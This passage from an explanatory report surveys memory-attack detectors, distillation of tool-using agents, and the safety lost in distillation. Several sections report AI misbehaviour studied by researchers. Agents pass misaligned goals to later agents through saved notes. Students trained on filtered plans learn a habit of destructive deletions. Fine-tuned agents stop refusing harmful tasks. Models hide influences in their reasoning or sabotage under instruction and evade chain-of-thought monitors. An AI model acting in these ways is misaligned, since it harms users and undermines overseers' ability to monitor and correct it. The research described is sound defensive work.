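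Memory can cause an unsafe answer only if the agent first retrieves something unsuitable, so a monitor can look for problems before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that checks whether the people and details in a question match those in the retrieved memories. It detected 97.0% of memory-induced violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar stream.

It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, were 0.692 and 0.573. These imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct. The labels used to score the alarms came from the same overly strict judge, so some alarms that counted as correct were probably false too. After an alarm, the system can remove the suspicious memories, answer without memory or ask for verification, so frequent false alarms would take away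 much of the benefit of having a memory.

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "memory drift" differently, to mean a planted or misleading memory that changes what an agent does. Their detector gives each retrieved memory a risk score before the agent acts. They tested it on three benchmarks of memory attacks, with three models as the agent. A harmful memory received a higher score than a harmless one 77% to 94% of the time. At a setting that flagged 10% of harmless memories, the detector caught 48% to 73% of harmful ones.

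Harmful memories are rare, so even a detector with a 10% false alarm rate can flag more harmless memories than harmful ones. In one test, about 41 of every 1,000 retrieved memories were harmful, and the detector caught 55% of them. For every 1,000 memories, it would therefore flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones.

Pan and colleagues reduce this drawback by rewriting flagged memories to remove the harmful part, instead of deleting them. In separate tests of the full defence, attacks succeeded 20% to 77% of the time without protection and 3% to 6% with it. Agents with the defence also completed more of their ordinary tasks, although it added about 1.5 seconds per task.

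These are good results against planted memories, but they don't show whether the detector would catch a preference that had slowly changed through repeated summaries. The detector also learned from experiments that altered one memory at a time, so it may miss harm that several memories cause together.

### Stored content, agents' own notes and attackers

The leaked patient notes and the wrong tool settings came from stored entries that were harmless in their original context, so an overseer reviewing each entry before it was saved would have had little reason to reject it. The better safeguard is to control which memories an agent can retrieve for a given task. A separate store for each patient would prevent one patient's notes from reaching another, but the agent could no longer apply what it had learned from one case to the next.

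In the severance summary and the spicy food example, the system's rewriting made the note wrong, and a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the note with the original messages. The credentials leaked for two reasons. The agent wrote unsafe instructions, and it followed them more often as harmless material built up around them. Agents can also write harmful notes deliberately, as they did on the message board before the Hugging Face attack. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that agents made misaligned by prompting could sometimes use saved notes to pass their goals to later agents that hadn't been prompted that way.

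In Pan and colleagues' tests, attackers planted the memories. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that stored text can become "silently authoritative" when an agent later treats it as established knowledge. They add that experiments on planted memories don't show how common such attacks are in practice.

Summaries can also hide an attacker's influence on a memory. If an agent reads a malicious web page and saves a summary of it, a record of who wrote the summary will list only the agent. The memory system therefore has to record where the information came from and keep that record through every later rewrite.

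## Training a model on a tool user's work: keeping the tool or absorbing it

Distillation trains a model, called the student, to copy the work of an agent, called the teacher. This training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, whereas a saved note changes only what an agent reads. When the teacher is an agent amplified with tools, its developers have to choose whether to retain the tools, so that the student learns to call them, or internalize them, so that it learns to give the results without calling anything.

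*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about what $100 invested in Apple shares in 2010 would have been worth by 2020. A teacher model with tools can look up the share prices and run code to do the arithmetic. A student model that keeps the tools learns to make that lookup and write that code, while one that works without them learns to give the prices and the result from memory. If the next question is about Nokia, the student with tools can repeat the procedure, but the student without them must have memorized Nokia's share prices too.

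### Two training objectives

The record of a tool user's work is a series of steps. At step t, the teacher writes some reasoning r<sub>t</sub>, makes a tool call a<sub>t</sub>, and receives a result o<sub>t</sub>. To retain the tools, developers adjust the student's weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L<sub>retain</sub>(θ) = −E Σ<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(r<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub> | x, h<sub>t</sub>)

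In this formula, x is the task and h<sub>t</sub> is everything in the record before step t, including earlier results. p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the student would write what the teacher wrote, Σ sums over the steps, and E averages over tasks and records. The minus sign and the logarithm turn low probabilities into large penalties. A probability of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

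The student reads the results o<sub>t</sub>, but the formula doesn't penalise it for failing to predict them. The tool will supply the results when the student is in use, and training the student to predict search results would teach it to make them up.

To internalize the tools, developers first need a written solution y that contains no tool calls. They then minimise

L<sub>internal</sub>(θ) = −E Σ<sub>n</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>n</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>…y<sub>n−1</sub>)

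where y<sub>n</sub> is the n-th token of the solution. Any fact or figure that came from a tool is now part of the text the student has to produce. Ordinary reasoning distillation uses the same formula, except that its teacher had no tools and worked everything out in words.

### What a student can absorb

A student can absorb skills it uses often and facts that rarely change, such as how to read a bar chart or which country Lyon is in. It has much more trouble with long exact calculations, where errors compound as they do in a tree of agents. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and catches no mistakes, it gets a 20-step calculation right with probability

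0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

To get 99% of these calculations right, it would have to make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

An interpreter makes no arithmetic errors, but a student that uses one can still write the wrong program. If it does so 3% of the time regardless of the number of steps, it is right 97% of the time. A student that calculates without the interpreter and gets each step right 99% of the time does about equally well on three steps (0.99³ ≈ 0.97), but is right only about 82% of the time on twenty, 15 points lower. Longer calculations can require more complicated programs, so in practice the error rate of the student with the interpreter would probably rise too, though more slowly.

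*T1* (2025) makes a similar case for small models that check sums. If a and b can each be any number from 0 to 999, and c any number from 0 to 1,998, there are almost two billion statements of the form a + b = c to judge true or false. A model that calls a calculator can avoid memorizing them. The example overstates the calculator's advantage, because a model that has learned to carry digits doesn't need to memorize them either, but many useful collections of facts can't be derived from a rule in this way.

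Training can't teach a student model facts that didn't exist when its training data was collected. A model trained in March can't have learned an exchange rate from June, but it may still give one confidently if its training rewarded it for stating rates from memory.

### Agent Distillation: small students that keep their tools

In Agent Distillation, a method from Kang and colleagues, the student models keep the teacher's tools. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the students were models from the same family with 0.5 to 7 billion. The teacher worked through 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems using Python and a Wikipedia search program. Kang and colleagues discarded the records of its work that ended in a wrong answer and trained the students on the rest.

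For comparison, they trained other copies of the students on the teacher's reasoning without tools. A third set also received passages that a program had retrieved in advance. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, four on factual questions and four on mathematics.

| Student size | Reasoning only | Reasoning and passages | Tools retained | Tools retained, with two refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
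| 0.5B | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

With the refinements, each student scored at least as well as the next larger student trained on reasoning alone. The 7B student scored higher than the teacher did without tools (39.5), though the teacher scored 46.0 with them. The small students needed this training to use tools at all. Given only instructions, the 1.5B model averaged 7.9, largely because its code didn't run.

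The reasoning-only students were a weak baseline. The 3B model's average score fell from 29.2 to 27.7 after distillation, so the teacher's plain reasoning added nothing to what the model already knew. Part of Agent Distillation's advantage is that it taught the students something new.

Tools also made the students worse at some tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3B student scored 61.8 after reasoning distillation and 54.0 with tools. The teacher also scored lower with tools, at 69.2 compared with 79.2 without them. Kang and colleagues noticed that with tools the teacher tended to start calculating at once, whereas without them it first worked out what the problem required. Some problems also need algebraic insight that code doesn't supply. On GSM-Hard, which has simpler problems with large numbers, the same student improved from 56.8 to 64.2 with tools.

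Their first refinement addressed the hasty start by having the teacher write its opening thought as if it had no tools, then continue from there as an agent. The second applied when the student was in use. At each step the student generated eight pieces of code, and the system discarded any that failed to run and kept one with the most common output. This takes more computation than a single attempt. When the reasoning-only 3B student's answer was also chosen by vote among several attempts, that student stayed ahead on MATH but still did worse on harder competition problems and on factual questions.

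A student can keep a tool and still not call it when it should. As a side effect of the planned opening, students trained on it searched less often, perhaps because they had learned to state facts in their opening thought and then relied on them. Smaller students also searched less than larger ones and often stuck with the first document they found, even when it didn't contain the answer.

### Facts in the weights or in a database

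*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument for keeping tools that look up facts. It compares in-weight learning, where a model memorizes facts, with in-tool learning, where it learns to query a database. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "United Kingdom", and the number of facts is the number of names times the number of attributes.

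They prove two results:

- If a type of model can memorize any such database perfectly, its number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts.
- With a suitable retrieval tool, a model of fixed size can answer correctly however many people are in the database.

A count shows why memorizing has a limit. Suppose there are F facts and each can take one of V values. There are then V<sup>F</sup> possible databases, and each needs a different setting of the weights. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2<sup>bP</sup> settings, so

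P ≥ F log₂V / b

Storing just the birthplaces of a million people in a model's weights takes at least 500,000 16-bit parameters if there are 256 possible birthplaces. Better training can't lower this minimum, and current training may already come fairly close to it. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models stored facts at nearly the best possible rate. A model with a database only needs to learn to copy the name and attribute into a query, and then copy the value into its answer.

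The limit on memorizing applies only to facts that can't be predicted from one another. If children usually live in the same town as their parents, a model can store that rule and a list of exceptions. Odonnat (2026) reports that smaller models were enough when the facts were correlated. The result for retrieval assumes that the database is correct and that the tool returns the requested value, which is a much easier setting than a web search. The result also proves only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

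In small-scale experiments, models trained to write database queries learned a general procedure only when the database held enough facts, and they could then use it on databases they had never seen. With a smaller database, they began by memorizing and did badly when the researchers switched to a new one. Once there were enough facts for models to learn the procedure, adding more didn't require a larger model, whereas the size needed for memorizing kept growing in proportion to the number of facts.

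Odonnat and his co-authors also taught up to 50,000 new facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorizing the facts took many more training steps than learning to query the database, and it made the models worse at HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense. Models that learned to query the database kept their earlier abilities and still wrote much as before.

Models that use tools can still forget what they learned. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) taught models one task after another and found that those with tools learned each new task better but forgot more of the old ones, unless training kept revisiting earlier examples. A student model that gains a new tool every month may need regular practice with the old ones.

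### SpatialCLI: with tools, then without them

Facts are hard for a model to internalize because each has to be stored separately. A skill such as judging distance in a photograph is more promising because it applies to every photograph. In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to train vision-language models, which take both images and text, to absorb four such skills. Their tools were specialised vision models that locate objects, trace their outlines, measure depth, and estimate the direction an object or camera faces. To find the farthest teddy bear in a room, for example, a model can outline every bear, measure the distance to each and then give the location of the farthest.

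The training had three parts:

1. A much larger model solved tasks with the tools, and the student learned from about 2,000 of its successful records.
2. The student practised on about 10,000 further tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for its final answers.
3. The researchers collected about 42,000 of the student's own successful records. They used each one twice, once in its original form and once rewritten as a description with no tool calls.

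The rewriting took two passes. In the first, a language model put each tool result into words without seeing the correct answer, so that it couldn't invent evidence to fit. In the second, it received the answer and condensed these notes into a short argument, with instructions not to add anything the notes didn't contain. The student then trained on both versions at once:

L = L<sub>internal</sub> + λL<sub>retain</sub>

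with λ = 0.5, so the original records counted half as much as the rewritten ones.

Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of this last stage on SpatialCLI-Bench, a set of 516 multiple-choice questions they assembled for the project. All the versions used Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The token counts include the tools' output.

| What the student learned from | Score without tools | Tokens | Score with tools | Tokens |
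|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.3 | 2,738 | 66.5 | 949 |
| Final answers only | 52.7 | 19 | 52.1 | 28 |
| Rewritten records only | 71.1 | 227 | 62.6 | 235 |
| Original records only | 42.2 | 6,049 | 89.0 | 2,155 |
| Both, rewritten in one pass | 64.5 | 451 | 90.2 | 2,599 |
| Both, rewritten in two passes | 72.7 | 274 | 91.3 | 2,480 |

The student trained on the original records used tools very well but could do little without them. The student trained only on rewritten records did well without tools but nearly stopped calling them. It used about the same number of tokens with or without access to tools, and it scored lower with access. Training on both kinds of records gave the best results both with and without tools, so developers don't have to choose one approach.

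With the full version, the student scored 37.4 points higher without tools, and 56 points higher with them, than the untrained model did without tools. By that measure, the student absorbed about two-thirds of the combined gain from training and tools. The share was about 80% on MindCube, which tests whether a model can combine several views of a scene, but only 23% on questions about the relative positions of two cameras. On a test of rearranging objects, the trained student did slightly better without the tools.

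SpatialCLI-Bench probably favours the tools. Zhou and colleagues used specialised vision models to collect evidence from candidate images, and rejected images where the evidence was missing or inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote the questions and answers from the remaining evidence. People confirmed the answers, but only for images that had passed this filter. The result on MindCube, which other researchers created, is therefore useful support, although the student had trained on 10,000 tasks from MindCube's training set.

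When the student first trained on the 2,000 example records, it made about 2.6 tool calls per task throughout reinforcement learning. Without this warm-up, the average rose from 3.4 to 6.7, and the student did much worse on MindCube. When the student had no tools during reinforcement learning, its ability to use them began to decline after about 100 training steps.

The larger models absorbed more of what the tools do. With tools, the three trained models scored within a point of one another on each of the main benchmarks, but without tools the two larger ones scored 5 to 7 points higher than the 8B model on MindCube. Reproducing a depth tool's measurements takes much more capacity than knowing when to call it. The larger models also came from a newer generation, so size may not explain the whole difference.

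### Tool-to-Self: which gains a model can absorb

A student may absorb part of a tool's contribution even if nobody intends it to. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, measured this with tools that read text, extract data from charts, and find and enlarge parts of an image. They define a tool's usefulness as the difference between the model's accuracy with the tool and without it:

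U = Acc<sub>with</sub> − Acc<sub>without</sub>

They trained one copy of a vision-language model by reinforcement learning with tools available, and a second copy on the same data without tools. In the copy trained with tools, U peaked at 6.4 percentage points after 125 training steps and then fell to 3.6. That copy's overall score was still rising during part of the fall, so its accuracy without tools must have been catching up. Its score later declined, while the other copy kept improving.

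U can fall because the model has absorbed what the tool provided, or because it uses the tool badly. The model might also have learned the same things without tools. Cui and colleagues therefore looked at questions that the original model got wrong but could answer when given the tool's results. Their "internalization rate" is the share of these questions that the copy trained with tools could now answer unaided and the copy trained without them could not.

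They expected the rate to depend on what the model can see. A vision-language model shrinks a photograph to fit a pixel limit before processing it, which may make small print unreadable. A text-reading tool that works on the original photograph can then supply words that are no longer legible in the model's input.

To test whether a tool adds information, researchers can shrink the image as the model would, enlarge it again, and run the tool on the result. If the tool's output still leads the model to the right answer, the evidence survived the shrinking, and the tool was only doing a computation that the model could learn. Otherwise, the tool was adding information.

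The internalization rate on computation questions peaked at about 19% and later fell to 14%. On questions that needed extra information, it never rose above about 2%, which is within the noise. When the model received the images for those questions at a higher resolution, it absorbed the gains almost as well as on the computation questions. This is good evidence that the missing information was the obstacle, since the questions and tools hadn't changed.

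The same distinction applies to text. A student could in principle learn to factor 8,633, because the factors follow from the number, but it couldn't learn to work out today's weather in Lyon from the question alone.

Cui and colleagues then designed a training method to absorb more of the gains, using only examples that passed their test. It begins by putting the tool results back into the training objective:

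L<sub>obs</sub>(θ) = −E Σ<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(o<sub>t</sub> | x, h<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

This trains the student to predict what a tool will return. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the chance that the student sees a call's real result falls steadily from 100% to zero over 500 of the 600 training steps. When the result is hidden, the student has to write the result it expects and continue from there. The tool still runs in the background, and the student earns a bonus if its prediction closely matches the real result. The student also learns to imitate the way it reasons when it has the real result.

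This raised the internalization rate to 42%. Penalising the student for each tool call, a simpler way to reduce its tool use, gave 13%, and withdrawing the tools all at once gave 27%. Across eleven benchmarks, the full method scored an average of 74.3, compared with 70.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning without tools, and answered 3.6 times as fast as the same approach with real tool calls.

Some models that kept their tools still outscored the Tool-to-Self student on tasks with fine detail. On V*, which tests whether a model can find small objects in large photographs, the best of them scored 88.2 and the student 85.2. The models were trained differently, so the gap may not be due to the tools alone, but it fits the earlier finding about lost information.

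After its last real tool call, the student model kept writing tool requests and predicted the results itself. A reviewer could easily mistake this output for a record of real tool use. The predicted results had an average similarity of 0.78 to the real ones. That may be accurate enough for describing a chart, but not for giving a bank account number, which is useless if one digit is wrong.

### The two routes compared

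| | Retaining the tool | Internalizing the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Long exact calculations | Accuracy depends mainly on writing the right program | Accuracy falls with every step |
| Perception and similar skills | Usually the most accurate, and gives small models much of the ability of large ones | Can recover much of the gain if the evidence is in the model's input |
| Large collections of facts | Limited by the database | Limited by the number of parameters |
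| Training | Needs examples of good tool use | Also needs tool results rewritten as text, or a gradual withdrawal |
| Each answer | Slower, and the tool has to be running | Faster, and works without the tool |
| Freshness | As current as the tool's data | Fixed when training ends |

A model that has absorbed its tools can use far fewer tokens per answer. The SpatialCLI student used an average of 274 tokens without tools and 2,480 with them, not counting the computation needed to run the vision models. In mathematics, however, tools can make answers shorter. Kang and colleagues' 3B student wrote slightly less when it could use a Python loop for repetitive calculations.

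Whether absorbing a tool saves money depends on how often people ask the same kind of question and how quickly the answers go out of date. Suppose the extra training costs £6,000 and saves 1.2 pence per answer, so it pays for itself after 500,000 answers. If the facts change every month and each change requires another training run, the system has to give 500,000 answers a month to break even.

Hazy Research describes a way to edit facts stored in parts of a model, which may let developers correct individual facts without retraining it. Someone still has to notice when a fact changes. If the model instead looks facts up in a database that other people maintain, those people do that work. Keeping a search tool doesn't guarantee current answers, though. Kang and colleagues' student models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their searches could return nothing about later events. Replacing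 that copy would update the results for every student model at once.

For an amplification scheme, the evidence favours keeping calculators, interpreters and databases as tools, and training the student to internalize skills that it needs constantly and can practise using evidence available to it. A student that combines tools with internalized skills has to detect when its own answer isn't good enough. Kang and colleagues' smallest students were poor at this, and rewarding only final answers does little to train a student to check answers that are usually right.

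## What distillation loses of a tool-using agent's safety

A student distilled from a well-behaved teacher won't necessarily behave well. The student learns from what the teacher did on a sample of tasks, but some of the reasons for trusting the teacher may not be captured in that sample. For example, the teacher may keep a log that an overseer can inspect, or it may refuse kinds of requests that the sample didn't include.

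### Checks that turn into guesses

Suppose an agent deletes old files for a company. Before each deletion, it queries the backup system to check that a copy exists, and the log records the query, the reply and the time. A student model that has internalized this step writes "a backup exists" from memory and deletes the file without querying the backup system, so a reviewer has no query or reply to check.

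The student may still look accurate. If 98% of files have backups, a student that always writes that a backup exists is right 98% of the time, but it is wrong about every file without one, and those are the files the check was meant to protect.

Distillation also turns exact tests into estimates. A teacher that runs a program to check whether a set of invoices totals more than £10,000 gets the right answer at £9,999 and at £10,001. A student that estimates the total will make most of its mistakes close to the limit.

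An overseer could rerun the teacher on the same question to get a log of how it reached its answer, but the student may have reached the same answer in another way.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A student that keeps its tools still leaves a log, but it can soon reach situations the teacher's records don't cover. For example, a teacher that writes good database queries rarely gets an error message, so its records contain few examples of how to respond to one. The student writes a slightly worse query, gets an error, and has to continue from there.

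*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. A small mistake takes the robot into a state that the expert would rarely reach, where it is more likely to make another mistake. The cause is visible in the training objective, which *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) writes as

π̂ = arg min E<sub>s∼d<sub>π*</sub></sub>[ℓ(s, π, π*)]

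Here π* is the expert's policy, π̂ is the student's, and ℓ measures how much the two disagree in state s. The average covers d<sub>π*</sub>, the states the expert visits, so the student's behaviour in any other state doesn't affect its training score.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. If a task has H steps worth up to one point each, and the student has a probability ε of choosing a different action from the expert at each step, then

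J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ min{H, εH²}

where J is a policy's expected total score and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The H² comes from the student's inability to get back on track. The probability that it makes its first mistake at step t is ε(1 − ε)<sup>t−1</sup>, and if it is lost from then on, it loses the remaining H − t + 1 points. With ε = 0.01, the average losses are:

| Steps in the task | Points lost if the student recovers at once | Points lost if it never recovers |
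|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

When a task grows from 20 steps to 40, the loss doubles for a student model that recovers from its mistakes and more than triples for one that doesn't.

The bound is about lost score. An agent that gets lost may only fail at its task, but it could do more harm if it has a tool whose effects it can't undo.

### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

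Students can also lose safe behaviour that the training tasks never required. Adding retrieval made some models refuse less even though their weights stayed the same. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) studied training that does change the weights. They trained models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or of writing code to carry out tasks, then gave them ordinary and harmful tasks. The table shows some of the results before and after training.

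| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

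Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, partly because it had become more competent. Qwen refused slightly more web tasks after training but completed four times as many harmful ones, so it had probably been failing at them before. Llama's results on code are more worrying because it completed many more harmful tasks and almost stopped refusing, while its success on ordinary tasks didn't change.

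The trained models could still detect harm. Hahm and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it responded strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools". When they shifted the trained Llama web agent's activity in the direction the classifier had found, the agent's refusal rate rose from 0% to 95.9%. The training seems to have weakened the link between detecting a harmful request and refusing it.

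Their remedy sets the first few words of the agent's answer. All of the original Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Making the trained agent start every answer with "I can't" produced refusals of every harmful web task, but also cut its success on ordinary ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. They therefore had a language model propose 100 openings over 20 rounds and kept the one with the best combined score for refusing harmful tasks and completing ordinary ones. This raised refusal rates by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on code tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 2 points. The Llama code agent still refused only 36% of harmful tasks. The method also doesn't change the weights, so the protection disappears if someone runs the model without the opening.

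Other fixes change the training itself. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that even training on school mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially, and proposed a training method that protects the parts of a model's internal activity involved in refusing. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models that became broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code had mastered the task first, so stopping early avoided most of the misalignment. The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but using a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Nobody has shown that models trained on records of tool use also master the task before misalignment appears.

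In an amplification scheme, the teacher can supply the refusals these datasets lacked, if the training tasks include harmful requests that A⁺ refuses. The student can then copy those refusals, at least for similar requests.

### Traits that pass through filtered records

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gave reason to doubt that removing every record of a teacher model's bad habit is enough to keep a student model from learning it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love cats, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the rest sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had started from the same base model.

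Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a habit of using tools dangerously could pass to a student in the same way:

1. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response.
2. This teacher wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing reports.
3. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "purge", "wipe" or "clean".
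4. A fresh copy of Llama learned from the remaining plans.
5. The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or do something reversible.

The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of the increase came from the style of the plans, which were short and committed to an action immediately. Students of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions also picked up this style, and chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time. When the researchers let agents investigate before acting and carried out their tool calls in a simulated environment, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the original model.

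Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem. A second model, which had passed a test on known destructive plans, screened 1,200 filtered plans and removed only one, yet the student still learned the habit. The tools in the filtered plans were, if anything, milder than those in the comparison plans, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious.

The filter may even have helped pass on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the run, and in one run plans for only 22 of the 60 prompts survived. A student could learn something from which prompts are missing that isn't in any single surviving plan. In larger models the filter removed much less and the student still picked up the habit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

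The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three runs of the main experiment gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When the student was a Qwen model, the average rose only from 16.2% to 25.5%, and one of the three runs ended below the original rate. This smaller rise fits the idea that a shared base model matters. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found transfer without a shared base. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of tool use, some with harmful steps such as slowing down another program, and Llama 3.3 70B learned from them. Dixit then measured how often the student leaked confidential information in an invented office scenario:

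| Training data | Leaked |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful records by Gemini | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful steps made no difference, although records that had been harmless from the start did less damage. The remaining steps came from a plan that had included harm, and their order or wording may still reflect that. These figures don't show a general change in the student's aims, because they all come from a single prompt and none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests.

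Nief and colleagues argue that the original effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by learning a small addition to a model's weights instead of changing all of them. The effect weakened when the addition was very small or very large, and disappeared when training changed all the weights. In one case, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its input) matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

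Dixit also used LoRA, as did Dang and colleagues, so their results might not hold under full training either. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI models trained through a service whose method isn't public. For now, a developer can use a filter to remove bad examples, but can't treat filtering as evidence that a badly behaved teacher is safe to distill. The developer still needs to test the teacher's behaviour before distilling it.

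### How much the reasoning and the log reveal

Once a student is running, a reviewer can read its tool log and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use this reasoning to tell if the model is taking dangerous actions. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision.

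OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In the tests, Astra carried out a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or the full record. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its reasoning and generally harder from the full record, but easier from its actions and outputs.

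Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. When Astra reasoned at length, the gap mostly closed, except in a few tests. In one of these, an outside influence shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them plausibly without mentioning the influence. The improvement in monitoring its actions is partly real, since Astra's answers more often cited what had influenced them. But in one test, Astra scored better only because it hid confidential figures less skilfully than Sol.

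Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. When a model needs fewer written steps, the reviewer sees only the result, as happens when a model internalizes its tool calls. Astra also follows instructions about what its reasoning should look like much more often than Sol does, 60.9% of the time compared with 16.1% for reasoning of around 1,000 tokens. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that across 12 models the relation between this kind of control and monitorability varied from task to task, so the increase is a warning sign but doesn't replace measuring monitorability directly.

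OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Fewer flags are weaker evidence of better alignment when the model has also become harder to monitor, although these flags mostly concern visible acts such as deleting data or using a credential without permission.

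Actions and reasoning reveal different kinds of misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, monitors given its actions did much better than those given only its reasoning. But an agent that deliberately does poor research may leave a log that looks the same as one from an agent that did its best. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested small models that pass their internal activity through the same layers several times, and found that actions alone revealed much less than reasoning. With more passes, some final answers no longer explained what had influenced them, though the reasoning still did.

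According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses a looped design, mainly because other companies might take the idea further until no readable reasoning remained. OpenAI has not fully confirmed the design, and is fairly sure that architectural changes did not cause the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning.

Other developers report similar trends. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible. They say monitoring depends on five conditions: the model must need written reasoning, the text must be readable, the text must reflect the real computation, the monitor must catch harm in the text, and reading the text must add something to what the actions show. OpenAI, Anthropic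 and Google DeepMind have between them published a measure of each condition, but none has published all five.

### Logs, new labels and continued checks

These findings strengthen the case for keeping tools, since a tool log doesn't depend on what the model writes, provided the agent can't alter it. Programs can check the log for missing steps as well as bad ones. In the backup example, a rule could block any deletion that doesn't follow a successful backup query for the same file, but if the model has internalized the check, there is no query for the rule to test.

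DAgger (dataset aggregation) is a well-known remedy for compounding error. Developers run the student, ask the expert what it would have done in the states the student reached, add those answers to the training data, and train again. This method suits amplification because A⁺ can serve as the expert. If 1,000 tasks of 20 steps each produce 20,000 states, and a tool returned an error or something unfamiliar in 2% of them, A⁺ could label only those 400. Websites and software keep changing, so the labelling has to continue after release.

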